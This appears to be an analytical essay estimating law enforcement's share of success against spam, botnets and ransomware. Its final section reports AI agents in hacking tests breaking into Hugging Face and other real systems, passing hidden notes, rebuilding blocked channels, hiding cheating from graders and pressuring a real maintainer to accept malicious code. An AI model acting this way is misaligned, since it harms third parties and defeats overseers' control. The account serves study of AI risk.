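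Evil Corp members hid their role from victims by working through LockBit, but they left evidence in LockBit's records. After the seizure of LockBit's systems in 2024, investigators found that Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, Yakubets's right-hand man, had taken part in LockBit attacks on many organisations. In October 2024 Britain sanctioned 16 people connected to Evil Corp. Nine had been under American sanctions since 2019. The other seven included Ryzhenkov, whom the United States also charged over earlier attacks with BitPaymer ransomware.

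The National Crime Agency says that the harm attributed to Evil Corp has fallen significantly since 2019. This may well be true, but the agency is judging the results of its own work. Attributed harm would also fall if members had merely become better at hiding, because investigators would blame other groups for some of their attacks.

### Sanctions that come too late

Sanctions often come after a group has closed or changed its name, as every sanction in Meurs and colleagues' list did. Such late sanctions cannot have stopped the group's attacks.

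Delay is partly due to procedure. All 27 members of the European Union must agree on each person or organisation it sanctions, and governments are often unwilling to share the intelligence behind a proposal. The EU created its system of sanctions for cyberattacks in 2019, and by late 2025 it had sanctioned only 17 people and four organisations. Britain and the United States move faster. British prosecutors will not charge foreign hackers they have little chance of putting on trial, so sanctions are Britain's main way of naming them.

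Former American officials at RUSI's later meeting said they still named individuals because groups dissolve and change their names, but people keep their identities and contacts. A sanction against a member of a defunct group can therefore hinder that person's next venture, and a new partner has to consider whether victims will still be able to pay. One participant in the earlier workshop argued that leading members of LockBit, Evil Corp and Conti/Trickbot, another Russian group, had never regained their influence after governments sanctioned them.

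Evil Corp's history supports this reply only in part. The sanctions still applied to its members when they changed brands and made their work harder, but did not stop Ryzhenkov from attacking organisations under LockBit's name. A late sanction can affect the next venture only if investigators identify the same person again and tell potential victims. They managed this with Ryzhenkov only because they had seized LockBit's records.

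### Comparing the operations against Hive and LockBit

The Hive operation is a useful comparison because the FBI kept its presence secret. According to Security Magazine's *Countering ransomware*, its agents had access to the group's systems for seven months and passed decryption keys to 336 victims. Police then shut the group down in January 2023.

*Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, proposes four criteria for comparing such operations: how severe the effects are, how widely they reach, how long they last and whether attackers can reverse them, and what signal the operation sends. The paper, published by RUSI and the research organisation Virtual Routes, also separates effects on one group from effects on ransomware as a whole. Applying these criteria to the evidence above gives roughly the following picture.

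| Criterion | Hive | LockBit |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Hundreds of victims received keys, and the group closed | Police took servers, source code and affiliates' data, but the leak page returned in five days |
| Scope | Mainly one group and its victims | The group, nearly 200 affiliates and an Evil Corp member |
| Longevity | The brand disappeared, but another group used the software nine months later | The group was still much weaker in 2025, but had a burst of activity in June 2026 |
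| Signal | Police can watch a group for months without its knowledge | The group cannot protect its affiliates, and its leader has a name |

The Hive operation probably helped victims more during the attacks, since many could recover their files without paying, but the LockBit operation did more to damage trust.

Neither kept down the total number of ransomware victims. Google Cloud counted a record number of victims on leak pages in 2025, as Qilin and Akira replaced LockBit and other groups. Cisco Talos ranked Qilin first that year and reported that it claimed more than 40 victims in every month but one. Akira and Play came next, and Cisco Talos attributes part of their success to affiliates they took over from defunct groups such as LockBit.

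## How much of the defenders' success came from law enforcement

Nobody has measured how much of the defenders' success is due to law enforcement, but two rough methods suggest that it is less than half, and that the share is larger for botnets than for spam. One method adds up the measured effects of police operations, and the other looks at attackers whom police cannot arrest. Police can close or weaken a ransomware group, as they did with Hive and LockBit, and still add little to the defenders' overall success.

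### What an operation is worth over a year

A one-third fall in attacks is worth much less if it lasts ten weeks than if it lasts all year. To compare operations, we can multiply the size of the fall by the fraction of the year it lasted:

Share of a year's attacks prevented = fall in attacks × weeks ÷ 52

| Event | Fall in attacks | Weeks | Share of a year's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, 2016 | 30% | 13 | 7.5% |
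| Sentencing of a vDOS defendant, 2017 | 24% | 3 | 1.4% |
| Webstresser takedown, 2018 | 21% | 3 | 1.2% |
| Sentencing of a Mirai author, 2018 | 40% | 8 | 6.2% |
| FBI booter seizures, December 2018 | 32% | 10 | 6.2% |
| Booter seizures, December 2022 | 20–40% | up to 6 | 2.3–4.6% |

The last row uses Vu and colleagues' estimate, and the others come from Collier and colleagues' five-year study. The five drops in the Collier study add up to about 8 per cent of the attacks otherwise expected between June 2016 and April 2019. Excluding the two drops that coincided with court sentences, probably by chance, the figure is about 5 per cent.

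Even that may be too high. *DDoS hide and seek* (APNIC, 2020) reports measurements of internet traffic over 122 days around the December 2018 seizures. It concludes that seizing booters' websites does not help victims, because the badly configured machines that amplify the attacks probably stay online. One booter had registered a spare domain in advance, and three days after the seizure that domain was among the web's million most visited.

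More frequent operations might achieve more, but we cannot simply multiply the effect of one by the number of operations. The second wave of booter seizures in 2023 had no measurable effect on attacks. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), the researchers who studied both waves still favour constant pressure, to keep the market from ever feeling stable. They would count it as a win if only committed criminals still used booters. Attack counts could miss that gain if those criminals attacked more often.

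### What before-and-after studies leave out

All these figures compare attacks during an operation with attacks shortly before or after it. But running a booter was already illegal before each operation, and courts in several countries had sent operators to prison. The law and these sentences presumably deterred some people from starting a booter. That reduced attacks before the operation as well as during it, so the comparison cannot detect this effect.

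Suppose booters would carry out 200 attacks a week without any police. The general threat of prosecution reduces this to 100, and occasional operations bring the yearly average down to 95. A before-and-after study would find that law enforcement prevents 5 per cent of attacks, although it prevents more than half. The study would find the same 5 per cent if the general threat prevented no attacks.

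These studies also miss slow changes. Their models detect sudden departures from the trend, so if repeated arrests deter people over several years, the effect becomes part of the trend. Vu and colleagues also note that police usually time booter operations for Christmas, when more people are gaming and attacks increase, which makes the seasonal adjustment especially important.

Measuring the effect of the general threat of law enforcement would require comparing places or periods with and without it. Studies of the Convention on Cybercrime come closest. Wang and Kim attributed a 16 to 25 per cent reduction to joining the treaty. Better computer security may explain part of that reduction, but the estimate suggests that the general threat may matter several times as much as a typical operation.

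### Criminals in safe havens

If the threat of prison holds back a lot of crime, attackers who don't face it should do more damage than those who do. This seems to be true of ransomware. Russians led LockBit and Evil Corp, and few people in Britain or the United States have tried to run a similar group, although many have the skills.

Russia's record is hard to interpret, however. Ransomware may thrive there partly because skilled programmers have fewer well-paid legal jobs, or because criminals already know suitable partners. A safe haven may also change where criminals work more than how many there are. Living in Russia only partly protects them. They can lose servers in the Netherlands or affiliates in France, sanctions can cost them ransoms, and police may arrest them on holiday abroad, as they did Levashov and Nikolaenko.

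Russia's protection of cybercriminals has also become less reliable. Recorded Future says the state has moved from tolerating them to controlling them, and now protects them according to their political value. Russian authorities had left domestic cybercriminals almost entirely alone, but made several prominent arrests after Operation Endgame began in May 2024. Recorded Future thinks they arrested people the state could do without and shielded ransomware networks useful to it. It dates the change to 2023 and describes some of the arrests as choreographed, according to SecurityWeek.

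These arrests may have made Russian criminals more anxious, but they did not visibly reduce ransomware. Groups claimed 50 per cent more victims in 2025 than in 2024. We can infer little from this about what Russian police could achieve with a determined effort, because the authorities apparently spared the groups that mattered most.

Defenders have still limited the damage from these groups. Hospitals and companies have suffered badly, but most organisations can use the internet without paying criminals. Fear of prison can explain little of this where the attackers live in Russia and stay there. Technical defences and victims' refusal to pay must account for most of it.

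### Hackers who work for governments

Governments do not usually hand over hackers who work for them, so charging them rarely leads to a trial. In 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking into companies, and the officers remained in China.

Mustang Panda, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government, has been breaking into computers since at least the same year. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, China paid the group to develop a version of PlugX, a program that controls infected computers and steals information from them. The group's targets included governments, businesses and Chinese dissidents.

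The American response to the PlugX malware did not depend on arrests. The French police and Sekoia, a French security company, had found a way to command the malware to delete itself. The FBI tested the commands and obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024. By early January 2025, it had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The announcement of the operation mentions efforts to arrest the hackers but no arrests.

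A decade of hacking by Mustang Panda suggests that charges against one group of state hackers do little to deter another, though we cannot see which operations governments called off for fear of exposure. State hackers are also a poor guide to how criminals would behave without the threat of prison, because they mostly want secrets rather than ransoms and their governments may restrain them for diplomatic reasons.

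### Malware without an owner

Some malware keeps spreading after its operators have lost control of it or interest in it. Arresting them would have no effect on the infected computers, so these cases show what defenders can achieve by technical means alone.

One version of the PlugX malware spreads through USB sticks. In 2023, Sekoia's researchers took control of one of its command servers, which the operators had apparently abandoned. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that the server received connections from 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries over six months. About 90,000 to 100,000 addresses connected on any one day, though a single computer can use several addresses.

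Sekoia could have sent a simple self-delete command or a more complex program that would also have cleaned the USB sticks. Sekoia mainly used the self-delete command because it was less intrusive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. Thirty-four countries asked for Sekoia's records of infected networks. The researchers could find and disable the malware without knowing who had released it, but they needed governments to authorise the cleaning.

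#### How defenders contained Conficker

The Conficker worm is a larger test case. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched about four weeks earlier. Almost a third of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Every day, millions of infected machines tried to get instructions from 250 newly generated domain names.

Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage domain names formed a group to register or block every domain name the Conficker worm generated before its author could use it. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), based on interviews with 15 members, reports that the author responded with a new version that generated 50,000 names a day under more than 100 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .fr). The new version also let infected computers update one another directly.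 The defenders had less than three weeks to get these names blocked in over 100 countries.

The defenders mostly succeeded against Conficker. FireEye had given up a similar effort against the Srizbi botnet because of the cost, but this time ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, waived its fees. Mistakes in March 2009 let Conficker's author update nearly a million machines to the new version. In April, some of them installed a spam program and fake antivirus software, which removed itself in May. The author never used Conficker for the large attack that experts had feared.

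Police had little to do with containing the Conficker worm. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author, but the reward barely came up in the Conficker Working Group's discussions. One member described the American government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although the government did fund research that the group used. Police in several countries arrested people connected with fake antivirus software linked to the worm in 2011, about two years after defenders began blocking its domains.

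#### How many computers stayed infected

Cleaning the infected computers was much harder than cutting them off. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used almost six years of records from servers that received the worm's traffic. They counted internet addresses per hour, because a computer whose address changes daily would otherwise look like several computers. They fitted a curve for each of 62 countries in which infections grow to a peak and then shrink by a constant percentage.

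In the median country, infections fell by 37 per cent a year. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. The decline began before the arrests in 2011, and the researchers attribute the earlier peak to the worm running out of vulnerable computers. Countries with national programmes to help people clean their computers did no better than those without. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than the use of the old Windows versions the worm depended on.

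*Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) gives an estimate of up to 500,000 machines still exposed to the worm's control a decade after it appeared. If the million machines infected in 2014 had kept declining by 37 per cent a year, only about 100,000 would have remained. The counting methods differ, but the last infected computers were probably the ones nobody looked after.

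Neglected machines were a danger even without Conficker's author, because a weakness that let in the worm could also let in other malware. Asghari and colleagues found that 15 per cent of the internet addresses infected with another botnet, GameOver Zeus, also appeared in the Conficker records.

#### Why the author gave up

Conficker seems to show that defenders can contain a huge botnet for years without catching its author, though the author's caution may have helped them. According to Bekker's summary of an account by the journalist Mark Bowden, most experts now blame Ukrainian criminals, and the botnet attracted so much attention that it became "too hot to use". Some researchers the Rendon Group interviewed also wondered whether attention had scared the author off.

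The worm's first version avoided computers with a Ukrainian keyboard, which is another hint that its author thought about the police. The author may have lived in Ukraine and not wanted to break local law. The next version dropped this check.

One member of the group suggested a technical explanation, that the defenders might have deterred the author by making the botnet harder to use. In Becker's model, this raises C, the cost of the attack, without changing the probability of punishment. We can't tell from this case whether fear or inconvenience mattered more.

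Conficker's author also stopped releasing new versions, so defenders could block a known list of domain names year after year. A botnet is harder to fight when its operator keeps changing the software, as Levashov's repeated recoveries showed.

#### Botnets as a whole

A fall in the total number of botnet command servers would suggest that takedowns were reducing botnets generally. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2025) reports 16,796 servers in the first half of 2023 and 13,720 in the second half of 2024. The number then rose 26 per cent to 17,258 in the first half of 2025.

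Operation Endgame began in the middle of this period, but the decline had started earlier and did not last. The later rise makes it unlikely that takedowns caused a large, lasting reduction in the number of servers. It does not prove that they failed, because operators may need extra servers after losing some, and Spamhaus may have become better at finding servers.

### Why ransomware victims pay less

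Ransom payments peaked at about $1.2 billion in 2023, according to Chainalysis. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives the company's later totals as $892 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025. Chainalysis had first put the 2024 total at $813 million, then raised it as investigators identified more payments. It expects to raise the 2025 total too, possibly to $900 million. That would eliminate the apparent 8 per cent fall in 2025 but not the fall of about a quarter in 2024.

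Police seized LockBit's systems in February 2024, and payments to the group collapsed later that year. Ransomware payments overall fell by about 26 per cent, and enforcement cut criminals' income by that much if it caused the entire fall. The true effect is probably smaller, because companies were also getting better at dealing with attacks, but it could be larger if payments would otherwise have grown.

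Total ransom income depends on three things:

Ransom income = number of attacks × share of victims who pay × average payment

Arrests and takedowns can reduce the number of attacks, while backups, sanctions and legal advice mainly reduce the share of victims who pay. A few rich victims can raise the average payment enough to hide both effects.

#### More claimed victims

The number of claimed victims rose by 50 per cent in 2025, and payments per claimed victim fell by about 39 per cent, or 33 per cent if total payments reach $900 million. But attacks may have grown by less than 50 per cent. Victims who pay quickly may never appear on a leak page, so when a smaller share of victims pay, more are listed even if the number of attacks stays the same.

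Chainalysis estimates that 63 per cent of victims paid in 2024 and 29 per cent in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Suppose there were 100 attacks in each year and ransomware groups listed only victims who did not pay. The number listed would almost double, from 37 to 71, even though the number of attacks stayed the same. The real effect would be smaller, because many groups list victims while they are still negotiating.

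Still, there is little sign that breaking into companies has become harder. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures cited by The Record, and the firm that collected them blames an oversupply of cheap access. If police or better security had made access scarce, the price would probably have risen.

#### Backups and refusal to pay

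Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, also found that fewer victims were paying. In the third quarter of 2025, 23 per cent of the victims it counted paid. When criminals had stolen data without encrypting anything, 19 per cent paid, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*.

Other evidence suggests that refusal to pay has not become more common. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48 per cent of organisations whose data criminals encrypted paid the ransom, close to the average of the previous four years. Attackers encrypted data in 56 per cent of attacks, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. Sophos surveys organisations, while Coveware sees victims who have sought professional help and may be better advised. The large fall that Chainalysis and Coveware report may therefore not apply to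 the average victim.

Few victims pay when criminals only steal data. Backups cannot explain this, because restoring a file does not stop someone from publishing a copy. These victims may refuse because they doubt that the criminals will delete the data, and experts told The Record that criminals often break such promises. Police supplied some of the best evidence of this when they found supposedly deleted data on LockBit's servers. Enforcement deserves some of the credit for victims refusing to pay, but so do the lawyers and negotiators who had been telling them the same thing.

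Chainalysis also gives law enforcement part of the credit. Disrupting the large groups scattered their members into smaller ones, many of which use software so poorly made that victims can unlock their files without paying. The company also credits better incident response and pressure from regulators, but does not say how much each contributed. Coveware credits defenders, police and lawyers together. Both companies sell services in this field, but neither has an obvious reason to exaggerate the role of the police.

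Criminals have adapted to victims' refusal to pay. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a split between groups that attack many medium-sized companies for modest ransoms and groups that put more effort into attacking large companies. Akira, one of the high-volume groups, used a software flaw to attack a record number of victims in July and August 2025, and its victims paid more often than average.

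A few large payments can also outweigh many refusals. In the second quarter of 2026, the median payment recorded by Coveware halved to $150,000, but the average rose by 176 per cent to $1.88 million. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes much of the increase to one group, Silent Ransom, which stole confidential records from prominent law firms. Having a backup or closing down a rival ransomware group does little to help such victims.

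### How much spam filters did

Law enforcement takedowns lower the number of messages that spammers send, and filters remove most of those that still get sent. One way to compare the two is to count how many times each halves the amount of spam.

Cisco estimated that spam fell from 300 billion messages a day in June 2010 to 40 billion a year later, a reduction by a factor of 7.5, or 2.9 halvings. A filter that stops 99 per cent of spam reduces it by a factor of 100, or 6.6 halvings, more than twice as many. Google claims that Gmail stops more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, which would be about 10 halvings, but this is a company's claim about its own product.

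Law enforcement caused only part of the fall in spam volume. The Rustock takedown cut global spam by about a third, or 0.6 of a halving. If all police and court action together caused between 0.6 and 1.5 halvings, it would account for between 5 per cent of the total reduction (0.6 of 12.9 halvings, with the better filter) and 16 per cent (1.5 of 9.5 halvings, with the weaker one).

Filters also affect the volume of spam. When a filter stops more messages, a spammer can send more to reach the same number of people, or give up because the business is no longer profitable. Some of the fall in volume may therefore be due to filters. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out people who never became spammers because they feared prison.

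### Estimated shares

The ranges below are the author's judgement, not measurements. Each is the share of the overall reduction in harm due to law enforcement, including takedowns that needed a court order or police powers. It also includes an allowance for the general threat of prosecution, which is the most uncertain part.

Law enforcement accounts for an estimated 5 to 20 per cent of the defenders' success against spam. Filters remove far more messages than any takedown has, and they worked just as well on spammers in Russia as on those in Seattle. The arrests of Soloway and Ralsky had little visible effect on the total volume of spam. The share is unlikely to be near zero, because the Rustock takedown cut spam substantially and the botnet never returned. The upper end is slightly above the calculated 16 per cent to allow for people who didn't become spammers because they feared prison.

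Law enforcement accounts for 20 to 40 per cent of the defenders' success against botnets, mostly through takedowns. Courts and police helped remove Rustock and Emotet, and private companies could not lawfully have seized the servers or cleaned the computers by themselves. Arrests also helped in a few cases, such as Kelihos. But defenders contained Conficker almost entirely through private cooperation, and automatic software updates protect computers even from botnets unknown to police. The number of command servers in 2025 is also evidence against a higher share.

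Law enforcement accounts for 10 to 30 per cent of defenders' success against ransomware. Police damaged several leading groups, and sanctions and broken trust probably contributed to the fall in payments after 2023. The threat of prosecution also seems to keep most people in countries with effective police out of the business. But many of the most harmful attackers live where that threat is weak, other groups soon replaced those that police disrupted, and victims had several other reasons not to pay. The range is wide because payment figures depend heavily on who collects them, and because defenders have had less success against ransomware than against spam, which leaves less success to explain.

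## An AI attacker with no person behind it

Takedowns carry over best to an AI attacker, because defenders can seize a machine without knowing who uses it. Shutting a model down is the counterpart of arrest, and it works as long as one organisation controls every copy. Nobody has shown that the threat of punishment restrains an AI system, and distrust affects only the people such a system depends on. These points were mostly theoretical until July 2026, when AI agents with no criminal behind them broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. We can follow the response almost day by day.

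### Tracing the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. They ran on models that OpenAI was testing with a set of hacking exercises, and they were looking for the solutions to those exercises. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes their actions as unintended.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly with its own AI tools and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous agent system carried out the whole attack, which the company reconstructed from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not know which model the agents used, but suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a freely downloadable one without any. Both guesses were consistent with a criminal using an AI tool, which was the natural suspicion at the time.

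OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, where agents were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Nothing yet connected this activity to Hugging Face.

The connection emerged on 20 July, after OpenAI's investigators had found an account at a third company where the agents stored files, including Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI passed this on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face's own evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported.

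Identifying the source took nine days from the start of the intrusion. The arrests that Meurs and colleagues studied came on average 399 days after a ransomware group's first listed victim. The comparison is unfair because an arrest takes longer than an identification, but the gap is still striking. This time investigators needed only the machine, rather than an old email address or a resentful partner, because the machine's owner also had records of what the models had done.

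### If OpenAI had not come forward

According to *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had hacked another company until Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to learn what the agents could do. On 27 June an alert led its responders to the same set of hacking exercises, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July OpenAI took an internal server offline because agents had gained control of it, and it resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

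Even the alert of 19 July was partly luck, since it came from activity that played no part in the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after 13 July, the company might have started investigating much later.

Hugging Face's evidence would probably have led investigators to OpenAI eventually, but a server name would not have shown whether OpenAI was the source of the attack or another victim, since attackers often work through companies they have already hacked. To find out, Hugging Face or the police would have needed OpenAI's internal records. If OpenAI had refused to hand them over without a court order, identifying the source would probably have taken weeks or months. If the attacker had been a stolen model running on rented computers, there might have been no company records to request.

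Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use a model on its own computers instead. The Record noted that it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis.

Other victims did not notice the break-ins. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' test runs and found three cases in which the models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had detected the activity, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The search also missed a case from January, which Anthropic found in August while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator, according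 to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

At least two of these victims therefore had nothing to report to the police. A developer who keeps complete records and searches them can identify an AI attacker faster than police usually identify a criminal. But if the developer doesn't look and the victim doesn't notice, nobody may ever discover the attack.

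### What police and prosecutors did

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI noticed what its agent had done only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Reuters' sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). But the companies say they found the source, stopped the agents and repaired the systems themselves. It is hard to see whom the police could have arrested for the attack itself, since nobody had ordered it.

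State authorities turned to the developer instead. In August a group of American states sent OpenAI a letter demanding transparency and accountability, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*. Alabama's attorney general then opened an investigation, which Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported on 26 August. OpenAI had shut down the main model about a month earlier, so the investigation could affect only the company's future conduct. Soon after the incident, *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asked whether American computer crime law applies to a company in this position, and the question is still open.

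### Seizing the machines an AI runs on

The lack of a human operator is no legal obstacle to a takedown. The harder problem is finding the machine that the attack depends on. Hugging Face found that the agents had placed their control channel on public online services and that it moved automatically between them. Closing one account on these services would have done little, as would seizing one of Emotet's many command servers. But the agents depended on a model that ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop all of them by stopping the model.

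This dependence makes some AI attackers easier to take down than a botnet. Botnet malware can run on almost any home computer, but the most capable models need expensive, specialised chips. Relatively few companies own enough of them, and those that rent them out usually keep payment records. Such records helped police trace Emotet's customers. The advantage shrinks as smaller models improve, because defenders then have to search many more machines.

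The value of arrests and deterrence shrinks much further if an AI can copy itself. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper on defence planning, cites research in which models showed some potential to do this, including by copying out their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), renting cloud computers and evading oversight.

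Suppose 1,000 copies of such a system are running, and defenders seize the machines that hold 990 of them. If the ten survivors can double their number every day, there will be 1,000 again in less than a week. In general,

Recovery time = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ share of copies left)

With 1 per cent of the copies left, recovery takes 6.6 doublings, and with 0.1 per cent left it takes 10. If the copies double daily, defenders who are ten times as thorough gain only about three more days. That rate is invented, and a shortage of suitable computers would slow it. But the formula shows why defenders would have to find every copy, just as police had to take down all of Emotet's command servers.

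An AI attacker can also adapt after a takedown, unlike an ownerless worm such as Conficker, which stopped changing once its author gave up. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes for one another on an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and blocked this channel, but by 8 July other agents had improvised a new one. The booters that police seized in 2023 returned about as quickly, after a median of 42 hours.

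Takedowns discouraged some booter operators, but OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on any of the hacking exercises. Takedowns of AI attackers would therefore work only if they made recovery impossible.

### Shutdown in place of arrest

OpenAI's responders began in the first hours of 20 July by deleting 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabling 311 file stores that the agents used for messages. By 23 July the company had stopped all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack and locked away the weights. On 25 July it ended training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family that had been running with little traffic.

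Shutting down a model has advantages over arresting a person. It requires no extradition or trial, and it doesn't have to end on a set date the way a prison sentence does. It can also stop a thousand agents at once if they all run on the same weights, while police have to arrest people one by one. In the formula for incapacitation, r includes the attacks of every agent that depends on the model, and T can be as long as the developer keeps the weights locked.

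But even a developer searching its own computers took nine days after the identification to find the last version. An outside investigator would find this much harder, because no authority keeps a list of all the places where a model might be running. A developer also cannot recall a model that it has published for anyone to download. Thieves would have the equivalent of a safe haven if they took the weights to a country that will not order a data centre to shut the model down.

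Another model can also replace one that defenders have shut down. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the company's systems and used it to regain administrator access. The new agents did not need prior contact with the old ones or have to take over their customers. Defenders therefore have to remove what a model leaves behind as well as stop the model.

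### Threatening an AI with punishment

Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence would work on a powerful AI outside human control. Deterrence requires an opponent who notices a threat, weighs the consequences and changes course to avoid them, and they think such an AI is unlikely to share those incentives. They argue that economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may stop working once the AI can copy itself and secure its own computing power. They add that AI could make attacks harder to trace, which would weaken deterrence even against human attackers.

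Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, identifies a similar problem with AI agents that have not escaped control and still work for a user. Law and economics usually rely on incentives, monitoring and enforcement to keep a human agent loyal. Kolt argues that these might fail with AI agents, because people cannot interpret their decisions and they act at unprecedented speed and scale.

In Becker's model, a threat works by raising p × F, the probability of punishment times the penalty. This can deter an AI system only if the system knows about the risk, takes it into account, and would give up the attack to avoid the penalty. Prison is no threat to software, and a fine matters only to a system that needs money. Threatening to shut down an agent is unlikely to change much if it would stop at the end of its task anyway, and Hugging Face described the agents in its systems as working from a swarm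 of short-lived environments.

Generous and colleagues have in mind a system that tries to preserve itself. This creates a tension in their argument, because a threat of shutdown could deter such a system. They answer that copying makes the threat empty. Defenders will shut down an AI that has attacked, rather than threaten it, if they can reach every copy, and if they can't, they have little to threaten it with. The threat makes most sense before any attack, while the system still works under supervision and could lose that role.

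Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they might be observed. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work so that an automated grader would not notice they had cheated, but it found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. Hiding the records resembles restrictive deterrence, since the models kept cheating but tried to avoid detection. But the penalty was a lower score, which training had taught the models to avoid, and there is no reason to assume that a law would have the same effect. A threat could also make matters worse if it mainly taught a model to hide its attacks.

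### Telling a model that its target is a real person

The closest thing to an experiment on this question comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a hacking test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In the test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

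The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped it. They returned to the point just before the model submitted the code and edited the summary of its earlier work it relied on to continue. They made up to 16 edits, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model then resumed its task in a simulation, so it could not hurt anyone.

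The model attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. In separate trials from the same point, the researchers asked the model about the plan instead of letting it continue. After about four edits, it usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but with the same number of edits it still attacked when allowed to continue. Most of the other models tested showed a similar but smaller gap between their answers and their behaviour.

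The researchers also added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack. The model still attacked in three of 25 runs, which they found concerning, but the instruction stopped the attack in the other 22. The 16 pieces of information about the victim that they had tried earlier stopped no attacks.

None of this tests deterrence by punishment. The edits described who would be hurt but included no threat that anyone would catch the model, shut it down or otherwise penalise it. In Becker's terms, the researchers left both p and F unchanged. The edits are closer to the moral appeal that researchers showed to intruders on a Chinese university's network, and the instruction is a ban without a stated penalty.

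A real test would compare at least three versions of the summary: one with a neutral sentence, one with a ban, and one with the same ban plus a credible warning that monitors will detect an attack and shut the model down. Only the difference between the last two would measure deterrence, because any threat also implies that the act is forbidden. Researchers would also have to get the model to treat the warning as real, which is difficult in a simulation.

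The replay suggests one reason a threat of punishment might fail. Mythos 5 often explained away evidence that the maintainer was real. For instance, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack included explicit reasoning about real-world harm. A model that ignores or explains away harm to others could also ignore or explain away a warning that it would be punished.

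Practical obstacles had a clearer effect. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges. When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, the main reason in its recorded reasoning was an obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. Obstacles were also the main reason for two other models, while for the remaining five it was that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Defenders can therefore still raise C, the cost of an attack, even if the penalty does not deter an AI.

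### Inspecting and correcting a model

Defenders can study a captured model in ways that police cannot study a prisoner. Järviniemi and colleagues repeatedly put Mythos 5 back in the same situation, changing one thing at a time. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found that its models had learned some of their behaviour in training, where they sometimes earned rewards for getting around restrictions. It also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 hacking exercises (22 per cent), and that these made up 93 per cent of the exercises agents discussed in their shared notes. Developers can remove impossible tasks and stop rewarding models for getting around restrictions, whereas police can rarely change what made someone a criminal.

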